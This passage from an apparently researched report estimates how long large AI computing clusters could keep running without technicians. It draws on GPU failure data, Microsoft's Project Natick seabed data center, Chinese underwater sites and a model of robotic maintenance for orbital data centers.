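If a manufacturing defect weakened one bank in every GPU at about this pace, almost no GPU would run out of spares in the first three months, but most would run out between the sixth month and the twelfth. An operator who counted only failed GPUs would conclude after three months that the memory was very reliable. If wear also raised the rate of new faults, the number of working GPUs would drop even more steeply.

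Operators can avoid this mistake by tracking the spares. NVIDIA's driver reports how many banks have all, most, some or none of their spare rows left. Meta's researchers have also published *row_remap*, a small program that checks each GPU for pending and failed remappings. Software can use this information to move important work to GPUs with more spares, but it can't add spare rows.

### Resending data and switching lasers

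NVLink handles errors by sending the data again. The sending GPU adds a checksum to each packet, a short number calculated from the packet's contents, and the receiving GPU repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the link resends everything after the last good packet.

Resending packets works well for brief disturbances, but a damaged wire will corrupt the repeated packets too. Delta's A100s logged 1,922 NVLink errors, 42 percent of which affected two or more GPUs. About 80 jobs ran into such errors, and 43 of them failed. Cui and colleagues at first credited resending for the survival of the others. The published version of the study offers another explanation, that some jobs may not have been using the link when the error occurred. It is therefore unclear how much resending helped on Delta.

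Connections can also have spare lanes. The high-bandwidth memory standard provides a few in each stack, which can replace data lanes with broken connections.

Spare lasers follow the same principle. Kohli and Teissier calculate their effect from the laser maker Coherent's reliability data, assuming at most 0.2 failures per billion hours for each optical link:

| Optical module | Failures per billion hours, no spares | With spares |
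|---|---|---|
| 32 fast laser links | 6.4 | About 1 (two spares) |
| 512 slower laser links | About 100 | About 10 (10 percent spares) |
| Array of tiny LEDs | 160 | Under 10 (15 percent spares) |

A site with 100,000 of the 512-link modules would have about 88 module failures a year without spares and about nine with them.

These estimates look cautious. At 0.2 failures per billion hours, a 512-link module has less than a 1 percent chance of losing a link in ten years. If links failed independently, a single spare would prevent nearly all module failures, and 51 spares would almost never run out. The estimated reduction of only 90 percent allows for shared causes, such as overheating or a bad production batch, which can disable the spares too. But the failure rate is itself an estimate from a manufacturer's data, and modules in a hot server may fail more often.

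A link can keep carrying data while it switches to a spare channel. Kohli and Teissier describe a Microsoft design that sends data over many slow LED channels and uses extra channels for error correction. When an LED fails, the receiver reconstructs the missing bits until a spare takes over. Some competing optical designs put several channels on one light path, so a single fault can also disrupt neighboring channels.

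### Rewiring around dead blocks and dead cores

Google can change the wiring between its TPUs without anyone touching a cable. A TPU v4 cluster has 4,096 chips in 64 blocks of 64. Optical circuit switches connect the blocks, using tiny mirrors to direct light from one fiber into another. If a block contains a broken server, software tilts the mirrors to connect a healthy block in its place. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint.

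The benefit is large because the healthy blocks don't have to be next to one another. Each block has 16 servers, with four TPUs each. If 1 percent of servers are broken at random, the share of blocks with no broken server is

$$0.99^{16} \approx 85\%,$$

or about 54 of the 64. Suppose a job needs 1,024 TPUs, which is 16 blocks. With fixed wiring, a particular group of 16 blocks would be free of broken servers only 8 percent of the time. With the switches, any 16 healthy blocks will do, so the cluster can usually run three such jobs at once.

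Even with rewiring, a broken server takes its whole block out of use if the job needs complete blocks. In this example, about ten blocks would be out of use, although only some 40 of the 4,096 TPUs are in broken servers. Technicians normally repair these servers and return the blocks to service. Without repairs, fewer than 16 healthy blocks would remain once about 8 percent of servers had failed, since the healthy share of blocks would then be $0.92^{16} \approx 26\%$, or about 17 blocks. The switches have a few spare ports, but the switches also need power and can fail.

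Wafer-scale chips do something similar on a much finer scale. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into separate chips. Its WSE-3 has about 970,000 small cores and uses 900,000 of them. Connections on the wafer route data around a defective core, so a defect disables about 0.05 square millimeters of silicon.

Ordinary GPUs have spare cores too. The H100 design has 144 groups of cores, and NVIDIA enables 132 of them in the version for large servers. In both cases, the main purpose of the spares is to make chips with manufacturing defects usable. The manufacturer finds the bad cores and configures the chip to avoid them before it ships. Published figures mostly cover these factory defects, and tolerating them doesn't prove that a chip can retire cores that fail after years of use.

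A wafer also has a much larger fault domain for anything its cores share. Losing one core has almost no effect, but a power supply or cooling failure stops all 900,000 cores.

### Chips that test themselves

Switching to a spare requires knowing which part is bad. Many chips contain test circuits that feed known inputs into a section of the chip and compare the outputs with the correct ones. For memory, the circuit writes a pattern and reads it back. Manufacturers developed these tests for the factory, but a chip can also run them in service when a section is idle. This could help find the defective circuits that cause silent data corruption.

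NVIDIA has built what it calls a reliability engine into its Blackwell GPUs. The company claims that its monitoring software tracks thousands of data points, predicts likely causes of downtime and quickly locates faults. NVIDIA describes a second version as having real-time health checks and "proactive maintenance", according to ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches the Rubin AI Platform*.

These are NVIDIA's own claims, and its announcements include no figures for how many faults the engine catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Proactive maintenance usually means a technician replaces the part before it fails, which is impossible at an unattended site.

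### Software that acts on the warnings

In data centers, "self-healing" usually refers to software that finds a faulty server, takes it out of use and requests a repair. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a large operator. (Three of the four researchers work at Meta.) Firmware reads signals from hardware sensors, management software diagnoses the fault, and scheduling software selects a response. One of the operator's AI platforms still generated 72,550 repair tickets in four years.

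About 49 percent of these tickets involved more than one layer of the system. Tickets involving only one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while the 528 involving all four layers took an average of 36.5 days. Kulkarni and colleagues count a fault as spreading between two parts when both appear on the same ticket, so some of these cases may be separate faults that happened together.

Automatic responses can fail because a fault produces no signal or because corrupted firmware reports normal operation. Two programs responding to different faults on one server may also interfere with each other. Kulkarni and colleagues cite research on hundreds of cloud outages, which found that automated responses caused about 30 percent of cascading failures.

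Operators test these responses much less than the hardware itself. Before launch, the operator ran 233 tests on the platform with the 72,550 tickets, but they covered only 7 of the 34 paths by which faults later seemed to spread. The test plans for two newer platforms, with 459 and 384 tests, covered 24 and 25 percent of the expected paths. None of the three plans tested the firmware's behavior or the scheduling software's decisions. Kulkarni and colleagues propose a method of choosing tests that reached every path within 12 rounds in simulation, but they checked only four paths on real hardware. An unattended site would need much more thorough testing beforehand, because it would have no engineers on site to step in when an automatic response fails.

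False alarms would also be more costly there. Falcon, the ByteDance system that predicts GPU faults, was right in only 22 percent of its warnings about unexplained power faults. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 800 real failures a year, as at Delta's H100 replacement rate, and that software predicts all of them with the same 22 percent accuracy. If the software permanently retired every GPU it flagged, it would retire

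$$\frac{800}{0.22} \approx 3{,}600 \text{ GPUs a year,}$$

about 2,800 of them healthy. After five years, 83 percent of the GPUs would still be in use, compared with 96 percent if the software simply waited for each GPU to fail.

The software can avoid most of this loss by testing a GPU after a warning instead of retiring it. It would move the work to another GPU, run the tests, and return the first GPU to service if it passed. A false alarm then loses a few hours of computing. The operator would still have to decide how many times a GPU can pass its tests and then fail again in service before the software retires it for good.

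## Data centers built with nobody inside

Spare parts, fail-in-place software and self-testing chips make repairs less urgent, but nearly every site that uses them still has technicians. A few data centers have none inside, because people can't get in while the servers are running. Microsoft operated one on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and Chinese companies now run commercial ones. A detailed engineering model covers the upkeep that a large data center in orbit would need.

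### Two years on the seabed

Project Natick grew out of a 2013 proposal by a Microsoft employee who had served on a submarine. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the company built a full-size version, a steel cylinder 12.2 meters long with 12 racks of standard servers. According to its project page, Microsoft filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure and planned to run it for up to five years without maintenance. Marine crews lowered it to the seabed off the Orkney Islands, 36 meters down, on June 1, 2018, and raised it on July 9, 2020. Each operation took a full day and needed unusually calm seas, which made repair visits impractical, so Natick used a fail-in-place design.

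Published counts of the servers and failures differ slightly. Microsoft gives 864 servers, or 72 in each rack. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives 855, of which six failed. It compares them with 135 servers in an ordinary data center on land, of which eight failed. The BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* also gives 855 servers, but says that eight of them failed. DCD's numbers fit Microsoft's statement that the failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land:

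$$\frac{8/135}{6/855} \approx 8.4.$$

With eight failures at sea, the ratio would be 6.3. The BBC may have mixed up the two groups. heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea* gives the same counts as DCD and adds that the land servers had the same hardware as those at sea, but its percentages are ten times too low.

The gap between 855 and 864 remains unexplained, but it can't change the result much. Even if all nine missing servers had failed, the failure rate would be 1.7 percent (15 of 864), compared with 5.9 percent on land.

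If both groups ran for the same 2.1 years, the annual failure rates were

$$\frac{6}{855 \times 2.1} \approx 0.33\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8}{135 \times 2.1} \approx 2.8\%$$

at sea and on land respectively. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the two groups had the same true failure rate and servers failed independently, a result this favorable to the seabed would occur about once in 6,000 trials. But 14 failures are too few to measure the size of the benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 30.

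The independence of the land group's eight failures is also doubtful, because its 135 servers sat in a couple of racks. A shared problem, such as poor airflow in one rack, could have caused several of the failures. Microsoft's project page doesn't define a failed server, so it's unclear whether a server with one dead drive counted as failed.

### Why so few servers failed

In its 2020 account of the retrieval, Microsoft offered two main explanations: nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. DCD reports that Microsoft also credited the steady temperature of the sea. All three conditions differed between the seabed and the land group, so the effect of each can't be isolated from the failure counts.

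The Titan supercomputer provides some independent support for the corrosion explanation, since traces of sulfur in its air eventually destroyed thousands of GPU modules. But that damage took about three years to appear, and Natick was back on land after two, so corrosion could explain most of the gap only if it worked faster on the land servers than it did on Titan. The air inside the cylinder may not have stayed pure either, since cables and other equipment release gases. The team sampled the air to check for this before opening the cylinder.

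Steady temperatures should reduce the expansion and contraction that loosen connections, which Cui and colleagues named as a common reason for GPUs to drop off the bus on Delta. But a steady sea temperature does little to prevent temperature swings caused by the workload, because a chip still heats up when a job starts and cools when it ends.

Bumps are a plausible explanation because the land servers stood beside live Azure hardware, where technicians presumably came and went, though DCD doesn't report how often anyone touched the test racks. Microsoft sent the failed servers and their cables to its headquarters for analysis, but its project page still presents the causes as a hypothesis. In 2024, Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data center operations, told DCD that the company had learned a lot about how vibration affects servers.

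For a site on land, it matters which explanation is right. If technicians stopped coming to an ordinary AI data center, nobody would bump the racks, but the servers would still sit in ordinary air. The site would also lose the people who change its filters and look after its cooling. An operator could fill a sealed hall with nitrogen, but people can't breathe it, so every repair visit would require breathing equipment or replacing the nitrogen with air. This design makes most sense if the operator has already given up on routine repairs.

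### From 280-watt servers to AI racks

Natick drew 240 kilowatts for 864 servers, or about 280 watts each. The whole cylinder used less power than two GB300 racks, which can draw up to 142 kilowatts each. That is nearly 8 kilowatts for each of a rack's 18 trays, about 28 times as much as a Natick server. More power means hotter chips, liquid cooling and larger temperature swings.

The servers were used by more than 18 groups at Microsoft and, from March 2020, ran simulations for Folding at Home, a protein-folding research project that normally keeps processors busy. But they were standard cloud servers, with programmable chips called FPGAs to speed up some tasks. The results therefore don't cover GPUs, high-bandwidth memory or the links between GPUs, which are the parts that fail most often in AI clusters.

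Dividing the GPU failure rates from Meta or Delta by eight would therefore be a mistake. Nitrogen might well protect the metal contacts on a GPU board, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent a weak memory cell inside a sealed package from failing.

Natick also provides almost no information about shared equipment, because there was only one cylinder. If such cylinders lost their cooling or power connection once every two years on average, a terrible rate for a site that nobody can repair, this one would still have had a 35 percent chance of running for its 2.1 years without such a failure. The six server failures help estimate how often servers fail, but a comparable estimate for pumps and switchgear would require dozens of cylinders.

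Natick was raised after two years of a planned five. That was also too short a time to reveal defects like Titan's resistors or HPE's drive firmware, which took three years or more to cause failures.

### Why Microsoft stopped and Chinese companies continued

Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had no underwater data centers and was not building any. Walsh told DCD, "My team worked on it, and it worked." Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* notes that the company gave few details about its reasons. Walsh said only that Microsoft's research had become more focused. When asked whether Microsoft might build data centers with robots and no people, Walsh said the company was mainly interested in robots for moving heavy servers and still needed people.

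The difficulty of servicing and upgrading servers under water is a more likely reason for the end of Microsoft's Project Natick than poor reliability. Mark Seymour, an outside engineer at Cadence Design Systems, suggests this explanation in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*. The difficulty is a serious drawback when hardware changes quickly. A company that wants to install new AI chips every year or two would have little use for a container it plans to open only once every five years. As for reliability, Ben Cutler, who led Natick, said in 2020 that it had lost considerably fewer servers than he had calculated it could lose while still matching the cost of a site on land.

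In 2023 the Chinese company Highlander deployed a 1,433-ton commercial data center off the island of Hainan. Zhao and Cao report in *数据为啥放在海底* ("Why put data on the seabed?") that its shore station had fewer than ten staff and that the operator said in its half-year report that everything was running well. The project's manager said constant pressure and humidity, with no oxygen or dust, made the servers much more reliable. Chen (2025) reports in *Underwater data center deployed off Hainan coast* that the operator added another module in February 2025 as part of a cluster for AI.

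A site off Shanghai could become a much better test for AI hardware than Natick was. It opened in May 2026 with about 2,000 servers and a full capacity of 24 megawatts (Knapp, 2026, *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source*). If those servers use the full capacity, each draws about 12 kilowatts, in the range of an eight-GPU AI server. AlgeriaTech reports that the operator can retrieve the server cabins. It also blames a maintenance failure for the end of Natick, which doesn't match Microsoft's statements.

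Public information about the Chinese sites is mostly about energy. MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* puts the Hainan site's energy saving at 40 to 60 percent compared with traditional facilities. Failure counts like Natick's are hard to find, and without them the manager's claim about reliability remains unverified. The Hainan site has been in the water for more than three years, so its operator should by now have better evidence than Microsoft had.

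### About 400 replacements a year in orbit

Ships can't retrieve servers from orbit, so a data center meant to last there needs another way to replace its parts. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, published in August 2026, Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates how much replacement work this would take. The modeled cluster delivers one megawatt of computing power from ten spacecraft, with an eleventh in reserve. Its computers are housed in 200 cartridges of 5 kilowatts each, which robots can replace.

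For each type of part, the expected number of failures per year is the number installed times an assumed annual failure rate. The number of planned replacements per year is roughly the number installed divided by the planned replacement interval in years.

| Type of part | Number | Assumed failure rate per year | Failures a year | Planned interval | Planned replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
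| Computing cartridges | 200 | 12% | 24 | 4 years | 50 |
| Storage modules | 700 | 3% | 21 | 5 years | 140 |
| Transceivers and switches | 440 | 2.5% and 8% | 13.2 | 6–7 years | 70–75 |
| Power converters and distribution | 200 | 1.5% and 3.5% | 3.8 | 10 years | 20 |
| Batteries | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 6 years | 3–4 |
| Pumps, valves and controllers | 340 | 4% for pumps, 0.6% for the rest | 3.4 | 10 years | 30–35 |
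| Solar and radiator parts, flight controls, antennas, robots | 270 | 0.1–10% | 4.0 | 8–15 years | 10–25 |
| **Total** | | | **70.2** | | **323–349** |

The robots would therefore carry out 393 to 419 replacements a year. At the assumed durations for each type of job, handling the failures would take 87 to 172 robot-hours a year and the planned replacements about 422. Inspections, stock handling and similar work would add 50 to 100, for a total of roughly 560 to 700.

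These totals depend on inputs that Turyshev presents as design values, which tests and early flights still have to confirm. Among the failure rates, the one for computing cartridges matters most. At the GB300 rack's power per GPU, one megawatt supports about 500 GPUs. Four of them would fail each year at Delta's rate for H100s, and about 45 at the upper bound from the Llama 3 run. Replacing the 24 cartridge failures with these numbers gives a total of 50 to 91 failures a year. The assumed 12 percent is therefore reasonable compared with hardware on the ground.

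Hardware in orbit faces additional hazards. Radiation corrupts data and can destroy chips, launch vibration can crack solder joints, and small debris can puncture the radiators that release waste heat. In the model, each spacecraft's cooling system has at least four loops and about ten radiator panels, so one puncture removes about a tenth of its cooling.

More than four-fifths of the work in the model is planned replacement, and much of that swaps old electronics for newer ones. An operator who only wanted the cluster to keep running could skip the planned replacements of computers, storage and network parts. That would leave 63 to 84 planned jobs, plus the 70 failures, or roughly a third of the original workload. But the computers would stay in place past the ages the model covers, and their failure rates might then rise.

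### What the robots would have to achieve

In a one-megawatt cluster with 400 tasks a year, robots that complete 99 percent of them would leave four unfinished. Turyshev therefore requires that at most about one task in a thousand need outside help after the robots have retried, changed tools and called in another robot. At that rate, the cluster would need outside help about once every two and a half years, and a one-gigawatt cluster would need it 400 times a year.

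Some rescues would fail too. Over 12 years, a one-megawatt cluster would have about 4,800 tasks. To keep the chance of one or more tasks never being finished below 5 percent, each task's chance of never being finished has to be below about one in 94,000. This assumes that tasks fail independently, which would not be true if all the robots shared a software bug.

The robots also break. At the model's assumed failure rate of 10 percent a year for each of 12 major robot parts, this adds 1.2 repairs a year to the workload. One robot could do the yearly work in about a fifth of its available hours, but if a site's only robot broke, no robot would be left to do the work. If a site needs two robots and has four, each in working order 95 percent of the time, it has enough 99.95 percent of the time. The design also lets the robots repair one another.

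Hundreds of routine exchanges a year would be needed under the model, and nobody has operated space robots at anything like that pace. On the International Space Station, a robot called Dextre, controlled from the ground, has replaced batteries and cameras. Other spacecraft have docked with aging satellites to extend their lives. These missions involved few operations, usually with close human supervision.

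Evidence from computers in orbit is also limited. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 and used it to train and run small language models. This showed that a data center GPU can work in orbit, but one GPU is too few to estimate a useful failure rate, because even with a 9 percent annual failure rate it would have a 91 percent chance of surviving its first year.

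### Replacing parts, computers or whole spacecraft

Keeping people out may have reduced Natick's failures, but the servers still had a limited life. Microsoft planned to raise each cylinder after five years, load it with new computers and sink it again, and hoped to use the cylinder itself for at least 20 years. The site would need no repairs between these visits, but each visit would require a ship and a factory.

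The orbital design needs deliveries much more often. Each megawatt requires 5.3 to 9 metric tons of replacement parts, packaging and other supplies a year. The cluster starts with 21 spare computing cartridges for unplanned failures. This is enough for the 12 failures predicted by the model during a six-month wait for supplies, plus a margin in case more occur. If deliveries stopped, the 21 spares would last ten or eleven months at the average failure rate, however well the robots worked. After that, the robots could only move working parts between spacecraft.

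Operators could do without the robots if they threw away each spacecraft when it wore out or became obsolete. At 5 metric tons per spacecraft, replacing all ten every four years would mean launching 12.5 tons a year, while replacing only the computing cartridges would mean launching 1.25 tons. Disposal avoids repair work in orbit but requires far more manufacturing and launches, which people on the ground would have to carry out.

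Human repair visits also become more worthwhile as orbital sites grow, because larger sites have more of the rare problems that robots can't fix. Turyshev calculates that occasional astronaut visits start to make sense at tens of megawatts, and dedicated crews at several hundred megawatts to gigawatts. These ranges depend on assumed costs and are not forecasts, but an orbital site as large as the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus would fall within the range for dedicated crews.

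## How long a large cluster could run without technicians

No operator seems to have published a test of a large AI cluster running for years without repairs, so any answer has to be calculated from failure rates. Under mid-range assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could train a model at nearly full size for about three months. It could serve a finished model at half capacity for almost two years, and at 1 percent of capacity for six or seven years. Other defensible assumptions shorten these times to about a third or lengthen them by a factor of five or more.

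The calculation assumes that the cluster still has electricity, water and network connections from outside, and that no human or robot touches the hardware. Software can still restart servers, stop using broken parts and move work to other machines. The calculation excludes fires, floods and earthquakes, as does Epoch AI's analysis of training failures.

"Running" can mean three things:

- **Frontier training:** one job that needs at least 90 percent of the original GPUs.
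- **Serving at half capacity:** separate copies of a finished model, on half of the original GPUs.
- **Serving at 1 percent:** the same, on 1,000 GPUs.

A thousand GPUs could still run three copies of the main text-generating stage of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese language model. *ReviveMoE* gives the minimum for one copy as 320 GPUs.

### GPUs alone

The Llama 3 training record gives at most 0.09 permanent faults per GPU-year in GPUs and their memory. If each fault retires a group of $d$ GPUs and the rate per GPU is $r$, the time until only a share $x$ of the groups is left is

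$$T = \frac{\ln(1/x)}{d\,r}.$$

For half capacity the numerator is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. At the upper bound of 0.09, the results are:

| What a dead GPU retires | Down to 90% | Down to 50% | Down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 14 months | 7.7 years | 51 years |
| A four-GPU tray | 3.5 months | 1.9 years | 13 years |
| An eight-GPU server | 53 days | 11.6 months | 6.4 years |
| A 72-GPU rack | 6 days | 39 days | 8.5 months |
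| A 72-GPU rack, but only at the ninth dead GPU | 11 months | 17 months | 2.9 years |

The last row describes racks that keep eight GPUs in reserve. The racks run out of reserves at around the same time, so the share of usable racks falls from 90 percent to 1 percent in two years. In clusters that retire single GPUs, the share of usable GPUs takes about 50 years to fall by the same amount.

Cui and colleagues' data imply an annual replacement rate of 0.8 percent for H100s on the Delta supercomputer. At that rate, the times in the first four rows would be about 11 times longer, and half of the eight-GPU servers would still be intact after nearly 11 years.

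IBM's rate, 2 to 5 percent of servers a month, falls between these. IBM's own paper, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), confirms that its servers have eight GPUs each. If all the failures were permanent, half the servers would be gone after

$$\frac{0.69}{0.05 \times 12} \approx 1.2 \text{ years} \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{0.69}{0.02 \times 12} \approx 2.9 \text{ years.}$$

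### The rest of the server and the network

Wen and colleagues count more than 100 replaceable parts in a server, and most of them aren't GPUs. In the Llama 3 run, Meta attributed 14 interruptions, or 0.05 per server-year, to drives, power supplies, processors, system memory, expansion boards and server chassis. Adding the 32 cases of unplanned host maintenance raises the rate to 0.15.

Machines without GPUs fail at a similar rate. In a three-day test on the Trinity supercomputer at Los Alamos, about 19,100 servers had six hardware failures, or 0.04 per server-year, according to Lockwood's notes on supercomputer reliability. Some of these failures may have needed only a reboot.

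These rates are very small compared with the upper bound of 0.72 GPU faults a year for an eight-GPU server. At Delta's rate, though, such a server has only 0.064 GPU faults a year, so failures in the rest of the server matter nearly as much. They matter even more if software can retire single GPUs, because a motherboard failure still disables all eight.

*Reliability and Survivability Analysis of Data Center Network Topologies* (Couto, Secci and colleagues, 2015) simulated what happens to a network when nobody repairs its links or switches. In a fat-tree, a common layout with many parallel paths in the middle but only one link from each server, the share of servers cut off equals the share of links or switches that have failed. Network faults can therefore be added to the calculation as one more failure rate. Two other layouts, in which servers have several links and forward each other's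 traffic, did much better. One kept at least 84 percent of its servers connected after 40 percent of its links had failed.

At Alibaba's failure rates for links and first-level switches, each GPU's connection fails about 0.013 times a year, so an eight-GPU server with eight links has about 0.10 connection failures a year. A training job needs all eight links, but a model copy that fits inside one server can serve requests with only one, so counting every lost link as a lost server overstates the loss of serving capacity.

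Links may fail more often in other clusters. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) attributes 30 percent of hardware faults at DeepSeek's cluster, not counting NVLink errors, to the network links between servers. If links caused the same share of faults in a cluster with 0.09 GPU faults per GPU-year, they would add 0.039 faults per GPU-year, three times the figure from Alibaba. If a link lasted only five years on average, as in the estimate that *MCCL* repeats, half of the servers with eight links would lose at least one within about five months. Many of these failures are brief interruptions or loose connectors, though, so both figures probably overstate how many links would stay dead.

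### Cooling and power

Suppose the cluster occupies ten halls of 10,000 GPUs, and each hall has its own cooling and power equipment. A hall shuts down permanently when that equipment has used up its built-in spares. The rate of these shutdowns is the least certain number in the calculation, because published records come from staffed sites.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* offers a rough guide to the range. It sets a target of 1 to 3 percent for the yearly loss rate of whole 100-kilowatt spacecraft, and treats 10 percent as a sign that the technology isn't ready. A hall on land isn't exposed to space radiation or debris, but it is far larger and nobody would replace its pumps. The estimates below use 3, 10 and 30 percent a year. The higher figures suit a site used for training, because the power swings that Malik describes wear out batteries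 and generators early.

Vishwanath, Greenberg and Reed (2009) calculated in *Modular Data Centers* how shared equipment affects the expected life of a shipping container full of servers that nobody services. If the container was meant to last three years, relying on a single switch with a 5 percent annual chance of failing shortened its expected life by five months, because a switch failure would stop the whole container. Redundancy that lowered the chance to 1 percent reduced the loss to one month.

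If halls fail at rate $h$, servers at rate $s$ and network connections at rate $n$, the average share of the cluster still working after time $t$ is

$$\exp\big(-(s+n+h)\,t\big).$$

This is an average over many imaginary clusters. With $h = 0.1$, a site with only one hall has a 16 percent chance of losing everything within 21 months. A ten-hall site would more likely lose one or two halls in that time.

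### Failure waves and ageing

A shared defect can make any constant rate useless. At the peak of the Titan supercomputer's resistor failures, it was losing GPUs at 23 percent a year. Titan had one GPU per server. If the same defect struck eight-GPU servers, and each failure retired the server, half of them would be gone in

$$\frac{0.69}{8 \times 0.234} \approx 0.37 \text{ years,}$$

or four and a half months. The wave would reach an unattended cluster sooner if the hardware was already a few years old when technicians left.

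Ordinary wear also matters, but nobody has published failure rates for AI servers in their fifth or tenth year. The middle estimate assumes that server and network losses triple after three years. This is a guess, and the increase is much smaller than on Titan, where GPU losses rose about eightyfold.

The beta-factor model would add a small constant rate for causes that stop all copies of a part together. Within one hall, $h$ already includes such causes, but it leaves out any that would stop all ten halls, such as a bad software update to their cooling controls.

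### Upkeep with a due date

Filters clog and untreated water leaves scale in cooling towers whether or not anything breaks. The effect is more like a gradual loss of cooling than a random failure, so it needs a separate formula. Suppose the site starts with 20 percent more cooling than it needs at full load, and that the capacity halves every $H$ years without upkeep. The cooling can then support a share $x$ of the full load for

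$$H \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1.2}{x}\right).$$

With $H$ at 18 months, this is 7.5 months for training, 23 months for half capacity and ten years for 1 percent. The site stops meeting a definition when either its hardware or its cooling falls below the level that definition requires.

$H$ depends heavily on the cooling design. A site that evaporates water in cooling towers needs a steady supply of treatment chemicals, while one that blows air over sealed coils mainly needs the coils cleaned. Six months, 18 months and seven years seem reasonable as low, middle and high values, but none of them has been measured. The hall failure rate should include the risk of a leak abruptly stopping the cooling.

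### Low, middle and high estimates

The three sets of assumptions are:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server faults | 0.87 a year, each retiring eight GPUs | 0.24 a year, each retiring eight GPUs | Delta's GPU rate, GPUs retired singly; other server faults 0.023 a year |
| Network losses per year | 0.10 per server | 0.05 per server | 0.007 per GPU |
| Halls lost per year | 30% | 10% | 3% |
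| Ageing | Titan-like wave after six months | Server and network losses triple after three years | None |
| Cooling halves every | 6 months | 18 months | 7 years |

The low estimate uses the Llama 3 upper bound for GPU faults and adds 0.15 other faults per server-year, including host maintenance. The middle estimate uses the bottom of IBM's range, which already covers the whole server. The middle and high estimates count only half of Alibaba's network failures as permanent, and the high estimate also counts only half of the 14 interruptions from other server parts as permanent.

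| Definition of running | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 1 month | 3 months | 1.6 years |
| Serving at half capacity | 6 months | 1.8 years | 8.8 years |
| Serving at 1 percent | 1.8 years | 6.5 years | Decades |

In the high column, cooling sets the limit for both half capacity and 1 percent. In the other columns, hardware failures set the limit, although in the middle column the two limits for half capacity are only a month or two apart. "Decades" comes from the formulas alone, and no evidence supports extending either the failure rates or the cooling estimate that far.

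The training figures assume that every server works on the day the technicians leave, which is unlikely. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) includes a 160-day record from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, in which an average of 3.83 percent of the eight-GPU servers were faulty at any given time. The share was 7.22 percent or more for 1 percent of the time. If 3.83 percent of servers were already out when the technicians left, the middle estimate for training would fall from 99 days to 62, but half-capacity service would be only about a month shorter.

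Losing a single hall would also end a training job that needs 90 percent of the GPUs, since servers in the other halls would have failed too by then. At the middle rate, there is a 24 percent chance of this in the first 99 days.

The example settings in *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) give a similar estimate. *AIReSim* is a simulator, developed partly at Meta, of how training clusters fail and recover. A failed server goes through an automatic repair, which takes 30 minutes in the example, and then, if necessary, a manual one, which takes three days. The job stalls if no spare servers are left. The example job runs on 4,096 servers, with a working pool of 4,200 and another 500 in a spare pool. These settings are illustrative, not Meta's real values. If manual repairs stopped, GPU faults at the Llama 3 upper bound would use up the spares in 70 days. Faults at the bottom of IBM's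 range would take about seven months to do so.

An operator could also start with more hardware. On the middle assumptions, it would need about 148,000 GPUs at the start to have 100,000 working after one year, and about 320,000 to have that many after three years. Training software that can shrink its job would keep the run from ending suddenly at 90 percent, but the run would keep getting slower.

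### What moves the answer most

This table changes one assumption at a time in the middle estimate for half capacity, except in the last row, which changes two:

| Change | Half capacity lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Each server fault retires a whole 72-GPU rack | 3.6 months |
| A Titan-like wave starts on the first day | 3.7 months |
| Cooling halves every 6 months | 7.6 months |
| Server faults at the low estimate's rate | 8 months |
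| 30 percent of halls lost per year | 14 months |
| Network losses double | 19 months |
| Server faults at 0.09 a year, close to Delta's rate | 23 months |
| The same, and cooling halves every seven years | 35 months |

The size of the fault domain affects the time to half capacity more than any other assumption. When only GPUs are counted, it changes that time by a factor of 72, from 39 days to 7.7 years, whereas the Llama 3 bound and Delta's rate differ by a factor of 11. It is also the easiest assumption to check, because an operator can find out in advance whether the software can drop one GPU and continue, but cannot know the failure rate ten years from now.

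Better servers alone add only two months, because the cooling then becomes the limit. The hardware and upkeep limits fall this close together partly because of the values chosen for the middle estimate, and they would not always do so. Still, a site with very reliable GPUs may well gain little from them if its cooling towers clog in the second year.

If the cluster needs only 1 percent of its capacity, shared equipment usually matters more than GPUs. Even if every fault retired a server, GPU failures alone at the Llama 3 upper bound would take 6.4 years to reduce the cluster to 1 percent. Server failures at the bottom of IBM's range would take 19 years. A single hall with a 10 percent annual failure rate has an even chance of shutting down within 6.9 years. At 30 percent, that time falls to 2.3 years. A site with ten separate halls is much safer, since any one of them could hold the thousand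 GPUs required. But if the halls share an outdoor cooling plant or main switchgear, the site again depends on one piece of equipment.

Switching off hardware until it is needed makes the GPUs matter even less. Vishwanath and colleagues compared running all of a container's servers from the start with keeping the surplus off, assuming that servers never fail while off. The container's life differed by less than 10 percent, because it could lose only a small share of its servers. Their formulas imply that keeping the surplus off would make a container last 44 percent longer if it needed only half its servers, and 21 times as long if it needed only 1 percent.

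But hardware ages even when it is off. If it aged at a tenth of the normal rate, the gain at 1 percent would be about fivefold instead of 21-fold. That would still extend 19 years to nearly a century, far beyond the life of the pumps and capacitors, so the server failure rate would hardly matter.

### Earlier estimates

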